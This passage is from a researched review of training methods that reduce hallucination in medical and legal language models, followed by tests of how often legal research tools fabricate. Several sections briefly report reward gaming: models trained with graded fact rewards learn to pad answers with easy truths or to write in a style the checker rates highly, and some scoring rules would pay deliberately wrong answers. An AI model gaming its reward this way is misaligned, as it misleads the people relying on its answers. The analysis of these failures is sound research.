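| DPO, other text ignored (γ = 0) | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

DPO reduced the unwanted lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. At the setting that removed the most, 28 of the 33 reports had major errors, compared with 21 before training. That sample is small, but an automatic measure of clinical accuracy also fell at this setting. Training against one kind of hallucination did not remove the others, and at least three in five reports from every version had a major error, so none of the versions was fit for use without a radiologist.

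Supervised fine-tuning on the same edited reports didn't reduce references to earlier scans, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, so the fine-tuned model was still trained on reports that contained many of them. DPO could work with imperfect edits because the preferred report usually had fewer such references than the rejected one. Fine-tuning might have done better with cleaner reports, as it seemed to with the hand-cleaned patient summaries.

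### Wrong statutes as rejected answers

Rejected answers can also come from the model's own mistakes. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, tried this on questions about Chinese law. To measure the result, they built LegalHalBench, a test of 1,988 questions covering more than 800 legal provisions. The civil questions came mainly from people who had contacted a law firm, and the criminal ones from court judgments. Legal experts revised GPT-4-turbo's draft answers to the civil questions and supplied the relevant statutes.

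The main measure is the share of cited statutes whose name, number and content are all correct. A real statute cited with the wrong number counts as an error, as does an invented one. Three lawyers checked 100 answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic check in 98 of them.

Lawyers did not write the training answers. GPT-4-turbo answered 12,149 questions from a public collection, software found the closest real statute to each one it had cited, and GPT-4-turbo revised its answer to match. It also wrote 3,883 questions and answers from the text of particular provisions. After supervised fine-tuning on this material, Hu and colleagues repeated the following steps three times:

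1. The model answers the training questions.
2. A program drops the questions where the model cites statutes correctly and its answer closely resembles the reference answer.
3. For each remaining question, the model's answer becomes the rejected one and the reference answer becomes the preferred one.
4. The model trains on these pairs, and the improved model starts the next round.

The loss adds a term to DPO when the rejected answer contains a hallucinated statute:

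loss = L_DPO − ln π(y_w | x) / length of y_w

The extra term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer. DPO alone rewards a wider gap between the two answers. The model can widen that gap by making the wrong statute less probable, without learning the wording of the right one. The table gives the share of cited statutes that were fully correct.

| Training | GLM4 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
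| Original model | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary DPO | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then SimPO, a variant of DPO | 31.4% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then three rounds on hard questions | 38.4% | 27.4% |

GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 16.0%. The trained GLM4 did far better, but more than 60% of its citations were still wrong. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gain in both models. Focusing on hard questions helped GLM4, whose score fell to 28.5% without it, but SimPO did slightly better on Qwen2.

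Hu and colleagues also selected questions for training using the same measure as the main test, so a large gain on that measure was likely. On a separate ten-point score for the truthfulness of legal claims, GLM4 rose only from 8.5 to 9.1, behind GPT-4o at 9.3. They compared their method with retrieval, but measured only how closely the answers resembled the reference text. A firm therefore can't tell from this study whether training would produce more accurate citations than retrieving the statute.

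### Edits that add what the model could not know

Clinicians' edits can have the same fault as the uncleaned patient summaries, because they may add true details that the model never received, such as a blood result that arrived later. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 45% of edited notes contain at least one such addition, based on 30,000 de-identified patient encounters from a commercial product that drafts notes. An automatic classifier flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers checked a sample of only 20 flagged notes and judged 80% of them to be correctly flagged. With so small a sample, the true share of notes with such additions could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, and this range doesn't account for notes that the classifier missed.

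The researchers couldn't publish those notes, so they simulated edits using a public hospital database. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match the clinician's original summary. Each model then trained either on all the edits or on a filtered set, in which software had undone additions that the patient's earlier notes didn't support.

Training on all the edits made the summaries more complete but less faithful. On a five-point scale for accuracy, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 3.39 to 1.94 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2.92 to 1.95, while Gemma 3 4B fell only from 2.32 to 2.14. Filtering the edits prevented most of this loss and kept much of the gain in completeness. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries of ten hospital stays. For eight stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits.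 For nine, the model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original.

GPT-5.5 also did the filtering, and it made many mistakes. It agreed with clinicians' labels on whether the notes supported an edit for 117 of 150 edits to Gemma's drafts. It was much worse at recognising personal preferences, such as a taste for bullet points, agreeing with experts on only 13 of 25 edits. Also undoing preference edits gave mixed results. A company using real edits would have another problem, because its records may not show everything the clinician knew.

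### When software supplies the fact labels

The nurse practitioners who reviewed edits for Jeong and colleagues took about 18 minutes per judgement, nearly as long as it took to mark the patient summaries. Developers have therefore used software to decide which of two answers is more factual. If the software finds support for 18 of 20 claims in one answer and 12 of 20 in the other, the first becomes the preferred answer.

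In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues ranked answers by factuality scores. FLAME, a 2024 method, trained models in several stages, with separate rewards for factual accuracy and for following instructions. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler method that corrects existing preference pairs. They use GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated, then swap the two answers if the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual.

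It then gives more weight to pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. The loss for each pair is

−ln σ(β × (m − λ × Δh))

where m is how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, measured as the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO formula. Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. Ordinary DPO pushes less hard on a pair as m grows. With β at 0.1, for example, the push falls to 12% of its maximum when m reaches 20. With λ at 100, the value used for the main results, it is still above 99% at that point.

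Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some containing hallucinations they had deliberately added. The table gives results for five of the models. An answer counts as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini scored its factual accuracy below 5 out of 10.

| Model | Original | Ordinary DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
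| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, which fits the earlier evidence that people can prefer false answers. The new method led to less hallucination than ordinary DPO in all seven. The paper also describes the new method as a consistent improvement over the original models, but Gemma 2 2B hallucinated more after training with it than before.

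Some pairs contained two hallucinated answers, and the method kept these pairs with their answers in the original order. Removing them raised Qwen2.5 14B's rate from 0.8% to 2.4% but lowered Qwen2 7B's from 8.2% to 6.2%, so it is unclear whether developers should discard such pairs.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could have improved partly by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini grades highly. On a sample, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated well with people's (0.8, where 1 is perfect), so this is less likely to explain the whole gain. Qwen2.5 14B's score also rose from 50.0% to 58.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which is graded with a fixed answer key instead of by GPT-4o-mini.

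A checker's consistent errors are more dangerous than its random ones, which partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. Suppose a drug's recommended dose has changed and the checker still uses the old one. It will label the correct dose as a hallucination, the software will swap the pair, and the extra weight will train the model more strongly towards the old dose. If the same checker then grades the model, it will mark the old dose as correct. A professional needs to check a sample of the labels before training, and a person rather than the automatic checker should grade the final model.

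Answer keys written by professionals are a more reliable source of labels, though they cover less. Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa (2025), in *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used past questions from Japan's medical licensing exam for preference training. They ranked verified explanations first, then the model's explanations that reached the right answer, then those that reached a wrong one. Before this training, asking the model to explain its answers lowered its accuracy on later exams from 86.7% to 83.4%. Afterwards, it scored 86.8% with or without explanations. But the key covers only the final choice, so an explanation with a false statement could still rank above another if it reached the right answer. Kawakami and colleagues did not measure hallucination.

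### Collecting corrections from a live product

A company whose customers already edit its drafts can collect corrections without hiring reviewers, but it can't assume that everything they leave unchanged is correct. Suppose 100 drafts each contain one invented finding, and clinicians delete 60 of the findings but sign the other 40 drafts unchanged. If the company uses every signed note as an example answer, it will train its model on 40 invented findings as though clinicians had confirmed them. Counting only deletions would also underestimate the hallucination rate.

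In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, people who reviewed the same answers agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. They had not been asked to mark every fault, so they did not necessarily approve of the passages they left unmarked. A company should count a statement as confirmed only if a reviewer has checked it.

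The edits a company receives are also unrepresentative. A few enthusiastic users may supply most of them, and busy users may correct only obvious errors. Yao and colleagues' training set came from just seven physicians, who had received no instructions on how to edit. Paying professionals to check a random sample of drafts in full would show what ordinary users miss.

Even careful experts disagree about fact labels. In the data that Jeong and colleagues used to test their filter, clinicians unanimously agreed on whether a patient's notes supported a statement in only 149 of 236 cases. A third reviewer can settle some of these disagreements, but where lawyers genuinely differ over what a judgment holds, labelling one reading false would train the model to sound certain about an open question.

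It would help to ask users why they made a change, using a short menu that separates false statements from true but unnecessary ones, new information and matters of style. Reviewers needed little extra time to mark passages and tick reasons, which suggests that this is practical, at least for paid reviewers. The company also has to save exactly what the model received for each draft, because otherwise nobody can later check whether that input supported an addition.

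Confidentiality may prevent the company from using the corrections. For privacy reasons, Yao and colleagues did not have people evaluate the summaries based on their users' edits, only summaries from another dataset. Developers can use simulated edits instead, but these may not contain the mistakes that real users find. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) simulated edits to clinical summaries because expert annotation was too expensive. Law firms have a similar problem with clients' files. Removing names and dates protects the client, but when an edit corrects a filing deadline, it may also remove the correction. A firm should determine whether it may train on such edits before it starts collecting them.

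The amount of data needed is uncertain. Chaduvula and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 14B's hallucination rate was 5.0% after training on about 11,000 pairs, a quarter of their data, and 1.2% after training on half. Using all the pairs did not reduce it further. CH-Wang and colleagues improved overall quality with only 277 annotated answers, though they did not measure hallucination. A hospital with its own corrections could train on successively larger portions and test each version on the same set of fully checked notes. If the error rate stops falling, better labels are likely to help more than additional ones.

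## Rewarding correct answers and admissions of ignorance

Most of the corrections in the previous section replace one answer with a better one. A model also has to learn when not to answer, and developers can teach it this by changing what they reward.

Abstention is useful only if it happens mainly on questions the model would get wrong. As the example of models A and B showed, abstaining equally often but at random avoids far fewer errors, and a model that refuses everything is useless. Vague hedging is harder to detect than a refusal. "The filing deadline depends on the circumstances" contains nothing false, so it may pass an automated fact-check, but it doesn't help a lawyer who needs the date.

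### Training a model to express doubt

In *R-Tuning*, an early method based on supervised fine-tuning, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answer to every question, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The model therefore still trained on answers it didn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues later showed can damage a model's existing knowledge. A single attempt is also a crude test of knowledge. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times and added "I am unsure" to the half on which the model's answers disagreed most. This generally worked better.

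One test measured how well a model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On factual questions about subjects outside the training set, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 74.6 against 78.1.

The larger model also refused 96.6% of the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset, compared with 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The test included no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

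### Three rewards instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with three rewards: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c earns 2c − 1 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should answer only when c is above 50%. A two-way reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

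The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. It makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative, where

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.25, so the abstention has a positive advantage and becomes more probable. If it contains two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less probable. The two-way reward scores wrong answers and abstentions equally, so the model learns nothing from a group containing only these.

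Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a general question-answering benchmark. The table shows Llama's average results on CRAG and three other sets of general questions when the model received retrieved documents along with each question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on right answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
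| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Wei and colleagues used "I don't know" as the label for questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. They call this baseline R-Tuning, although the main version of R-Tuning kept the correct answers and added a statement of doubt. The best of their other baselines, an earlier reinforcement learning method called RLKF, was wrong on 35.4% of questions.

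On a set of CRAG questions that almost no version could answer, the model trained with three rewards abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong. The versions trained only to be right got nearly all of them wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the training questions, the original model got 83.0% right. The model trained with "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% and got only 2.4% right, while the model trained with three rewards abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

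Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstention. If abstaining earns a reward of a, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right, c, is above (1 + a)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, raising the reward through these values reduced wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, but also reduced right answers from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%. They conclude that 0 is best, but their main score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, values right answers, wrong answers and abstentions exactly as that setting does. A hospital that considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a missing one should prefer a reward of 0.5.

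### Checking a whole answer against documents

TruthRL needs a reference answer to each question, which developers rarely have for a long explanation or memorandum. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, developed a binary retrieval-augmented reward that uses documents instead:

1. Before training, software collects up to ten web pages for each prompt.
2. The model writes an answer, and the software selects the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
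3. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, compares the whole answer with the passages and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

An abstention contradicts nothing, so it also earns a reward of 1. With the reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question. The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. In the formula by Rafailov and colleagues, training multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that depends on its reward. Right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the ratio between them stays the same while wrong answers become rarer.

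For example, the starting model might answer an easy question correctly 90% of the time, answer it wrong 5% of the time and abstain 5% of the time. If training removed all the wrong answers, the model would be right about 95% of the time. If it started out answering an obscure question correctly 1% of the time, answering it wrong 94% of the time and abstaining 5% of the time, the same training would make it abstain 83% of the time. The method therefore needs a starting model that already abstains occasionally.

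Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on prompts from real conversations and measured two hallucination rates. In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On two sets of short questions, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. DPO with pairs chosen for factual accuracy reduced these rates less, to 53.4% and 57.2%.

In biographies, the model's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model was mostly leaving out false claims, although more than a third of the remaining claims were false.

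The researchers compared this all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore, a graded reward based on the share of claims that the documents support. A model can raise its VeriScore by adding obvious truths, as with any rate per claim, whereas the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until every error is gone. Models trained with VeriScore learned to write general statements that were easy to support. With a rating from 0 to 10, the model instead learned to write in a style the checker rated highly. Converting VeriScore to a pass or fail at 0.5 didn't solve the problem either, so the benefit of the all-or-nothing reward seems to depend on checking the whole answer as well as on giving no partial credit.

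The binary reward also preserved general skills better than VeriScore did. Qwen3 8B's average over ten tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning and programming rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary reward and fell to 59.6 with VeriScore. The comparison may be uneven, because Chen and colleagues apparently did not apply the same stopping rule to the VeriScore model. They stopped training when a version lost more than 10% on any of these tests, but the VeriScore model lost 23% on one of them.

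### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no answer, so even a model with perfect knowledge should decline them. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that rewarding correct maths answers made all four models they trained less likely to decline such questions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

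To reverse this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by, for example, deleting a number needed for the solution. The model received a reward of 1 for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem and 0 for giving that reply when the problem had an answer. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved only from 0% to 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems.

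The remedy reduced accuracy on ordinary problems. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition set. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of the untuned Qwen2.5 7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

Refusals also rose from 9% to 99% on SelfAware, whose questions are factual rather than mathematical. Shi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so the model might also have refused factual questions it could have answered. A bank that adopted this training would need to test the model on both answerable and unanswerable questions in its own field.

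### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give an answer with a percentage that shows how likely it is to be right. The user can then decide whether to rely on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with the reward

reward = k − (q − k)²

where q is the stated confidence and k is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

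If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected reward reaches its maximum, c², when its stated confidence q equals c. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Without the first k in the reward, it could earn the maximum by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Some other scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers even when combined with a reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence gets an expected score of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

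On questions like those in its training set, the model's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after training for correctness alone and 40 for the original model. If that gap came from overconfidence, an answer marked 90% could be right only about 70% of the time.

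Models also tend to repeat a few confidence values, and this can persist through reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved calibration with all five methods tested. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and Pang, 2026) combined rewards for right answers and abstentions with a confidence penalty for models that use retrieved documents. This reduced average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

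Another approach lets the user set the required accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) put a target p in each prompt and penalized wrong answers by p/(1 − p). An earlier attempt with the same penalty had failed because the model behaved the same way at every target. The paper traced this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If half of a group's responses are wrong and half are abstentions, their advantages are −1 and 1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the size of the penalty seldom affected training. For the same reason, TruthRL's 50% threshold is an ideal rather than a reliable prediction.

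He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards at high accuracy targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions Qwen3 4B abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 68% to 81%. Users can therefore make this model more cautious, but at the 90% target about one in five of its answers was still wrong.

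### Rewards from word counts

Checking every sentence with another model is slow, so Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, rewarded each sentence based on how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. A small program extracts the two names and looks up the count. The reward is −0.2 if they never appear together, −0.1 for one to four times, 0 for five to 19 and 0.1 for 20 or more. The model receives a separate reward for a correct final answer.

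When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The method raised accuracy for all six models on all five sets of factual questions, with Qwen3 8B's average rising from 32.4% to 37.7%. Training took less than a fifth as long as it did with the fastest of four competing methods.

The count ignores how the two names are related, so "metformin treats diabetes" and "metformin causes diabetes" would get the same reward. A true statement about an obscure judgment could lose points because few articles mention it. The method also penalises a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 3.0% to 4.9%, but if it attempted nearly every question, it still got about 95% of them wrong.

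### The price of abstaining

Any model that abstains will withhold some correct answers. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the trained model got 48.8% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it was allowed to abstain, it abstained on 27.5% and answered about 44.2% of the full set correctly. It therefore withheld a correct answer in roughly one abstention out of six, about a third as often as if it had abstained at random. On PopQA, where it could answer far fewer questions correctly, it withheld a correct answer in about one abstention out of 20.

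The comparison between TruthRL's rewards shows a greater loss of right answers for each error avoided. The three-way reward produced 28.9 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the two-way reward but also 7.8 points fewer right ones, or about one right answer lost for every four errors avoided. This is a good tradeoff if a wrong answer could reach a court filing, but it is less attractive for a lawyer who uses the tool to find leads and opens every case it suggests.

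A model can also avoid errors by writing less. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, training with the binary retrieval-augmented reward produced brief, uninformative answers with few false claims. Chen and colleagues prevented this by making the penalty three times as strong. A developer can detect the problem by counting correct claims as well as false ones.

The binary reward can also miss fabrications because its checker looks for contradictions. Documents seldom contradict an invented court case, since nobody has written about it, so an answer citing one may earn the full reward unless the checker treats missing support as an error. Developers of legal models could require every cited case to appear in a database, but this would not catch false descriptions of real cases.

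### Evidence from professional work

None of the results above is specific to legal or clinical work. Zhang and colleagues included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering law and medicine among many other subjects, but the model only had to choose an option. He and colleagues included AA-Omniscience, which has law and health questions, but the figures above are averages over it and seven other tests. Chen and colleagues' closest test to professional questions was GPQA. Wei and colleagues and Fan and colleagues tested mainly general knowledge. Shi and colleagues write that further tests are needed in law and clinical decision-making.

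It is also unclear whether any developer has used these rewards in a released model. Some of the researchers work at Meta and ByteDance, but their experiments used open models with at most 30 billion parameters. OpenAI's released model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains far more often than its predecessor, but that difference alone doesn't show how OpenAI trained it. The banking assistant by Katerenchuk and colleagues is a documented case of a product trained to abstain, but it learned from example answers rather than rewards.

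A firm that wants to use one of these methods can test it by asking the model the same questions twice, once allowing it to abstain and once requiring an answer. The second set of answers shows how often the model abstained when it could have answered correctly. The test should include questions whose answers aren't in the firm's documents, and a professional should read the replies, since a program that searches for "I don't know" will miss both vague evasions and helpful replies that explain which document is missing.

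## How often legal tools still fabricate

Lawyers mostly use general chatbots, or research products that combine a model with a legal database, rather than the small open models in the training experiments described so far. Researchers have tested both kinds of tool since 2024, but none of the research product tests described below includes a separate rate for fabrications.

### General chatbots without a database

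In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about US federal cases. They sampled 5,000 real cases from each level of the federal courts. The models had no retrieval, so they answered from memory.

A program could check the answers to nine of the 14 types of question against existing records. These types included which court decided a case, who wrote the opinion and whether it upheld the lower court. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of these questions and Llama 2 on 88%. Abstentions did not count as hallucinations, but they were rare.

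The other five types, such as a case's central holding, had no answer key. Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, so the share of contradictory pairs gives a minimum hallucination rate. For central holdings, it was at least 63%. The method misses any error that a model repeats. For instance, GPT-4 tended to state that a lawsuit ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although the court often sends cases back to lower courts.

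The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from district courts, where most lawsuits begin. Every model except Llama 2 hallucinated much less often about the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions, as measured by citations between cases. This fits the argument that models make more errors on facts that seldom appear in their training text. The models also made more errors on the oldest and newest Supreme Court decisions than on those from the 1950s and 1960s.

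GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models, but its average calibration error was 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for PaLM 2. All four models were overconfident. A lawyer who relied on GPT-4's stated confidence to decide which answers to check would have missed many errors.

These results are a baseline for general-purpose models from 2023 without added legal training or retrieval, so they can't show how much either would have helped.

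### Research products with retrieval

Vendors of legal research software presented retrieval as the solution. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said it reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw product "to nearly zero". Between March and May 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim on two Thomson Reuters products and one from its main competitor, LexisNexis (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025).

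They registered 202 questions in advance. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

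| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, out of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often per question as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it so often failed to give a full answer. When Ask Practical Law AI and the Westlaw product did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

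A single false statement was enough for a whole answer to count as a hallucination, so longer answers were at a disadvantage. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained an error. Length may therefore explain a little under half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

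Most of the published examples involve real sources. Westlaw stated that the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* treated collateral returned to a lender as a return of part of the loan, when the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described an earlier California decision as good law while citing the case that overturned it. Other examples were fabrications, such as a paragraph that Westlaw attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules.

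Magesh and colleagues also noticed Westlaw stating rules from overruled cases without citing any case. They suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then added citations, leaving out cases that Westlaw had marked as bad law. If so, a safeguard against bad citations removed the references from the claims that lawyers most needed to check.

The Westlaw product appeared to run on GPT-4, so the difference between 43% and 33% is the study's closest measure of the benefit of retrieval. The comparison is imperfect because Thomson Reuters had added its own instructions and checks, and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined. LexisNexis published few technical details, so the study can't show how much of its product's lower rate came from better retrieval, a better base model or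 any legal training.

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the product had retrieved to identify what caused the error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Some answers had more than one cause. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw needed a model that read the retrieved cases more accurately.

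### The dispute over Westlaw's error rate

The first version of the study omitted Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The researchers said that Thomson Reuters had denied their repeated requests for access, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and checklists written by the company's lawyers. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that this product was not intended for researching case law and statutes. The researchers then added AI-Assisted Research, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

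Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90%. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of customer questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

That is a fair concern, and Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates don't estimate how often hallucinations occur in everyday use. But this concern can't easily explain a gap between 42% and 90%. Accuracy in the study was highest on questions with false premises, the most artificial group, and lower on the kinds of question lawyers ask in practice. Thomson Reuters also didn't define accuracy or include any of the test questions in its reply. Even if the 90% figure is right, a lawyer who asks 20 questions should expect about two inaccurate answers.

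In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) proposed the term "errors" instead of "hallucinations", which people often use only for fabrications. The distinction matters when reading vendors' promises. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues found that its links did lead to real documents. But when they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

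The products have changed since these tests. A 2026 commentary, LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?*, advises caution because the study seems to describe older versions. Vendors have also become more careful in their marketing. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that Thomson Reuters later stopped claiming to avoid hallucinations and told users to verify everything.

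### Legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers

By 2025, ChatGPT searched the web by default, so retrieval no longer set legal products apart from the general chatbot. In *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared ChatGPT with three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Six law firms helped write the 200 questions, and Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025. It dropped one question for naming the wrong jurisdiction, an error that the lawyers and three of the four AI products had noticed.

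At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They scored accuracy separately from authoritativeness, which measured how well relevant and valid sources supported the answer. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for authoritativeness. The lawyers who wrote answers scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products, partly because the lawyers' shorter answers left out details found in the reference answers.

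Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with a minor factual error could still earn two. A product could therefore score 80% for accuracy even if most of its answers had a fault, with 40% earning three points and the other 60% earning two. Graders also gave partial credit for authoritativeness. An answer with some of the right citations and some that did not support it earned one point, whether the bad citations were invented or merely irrelevant.

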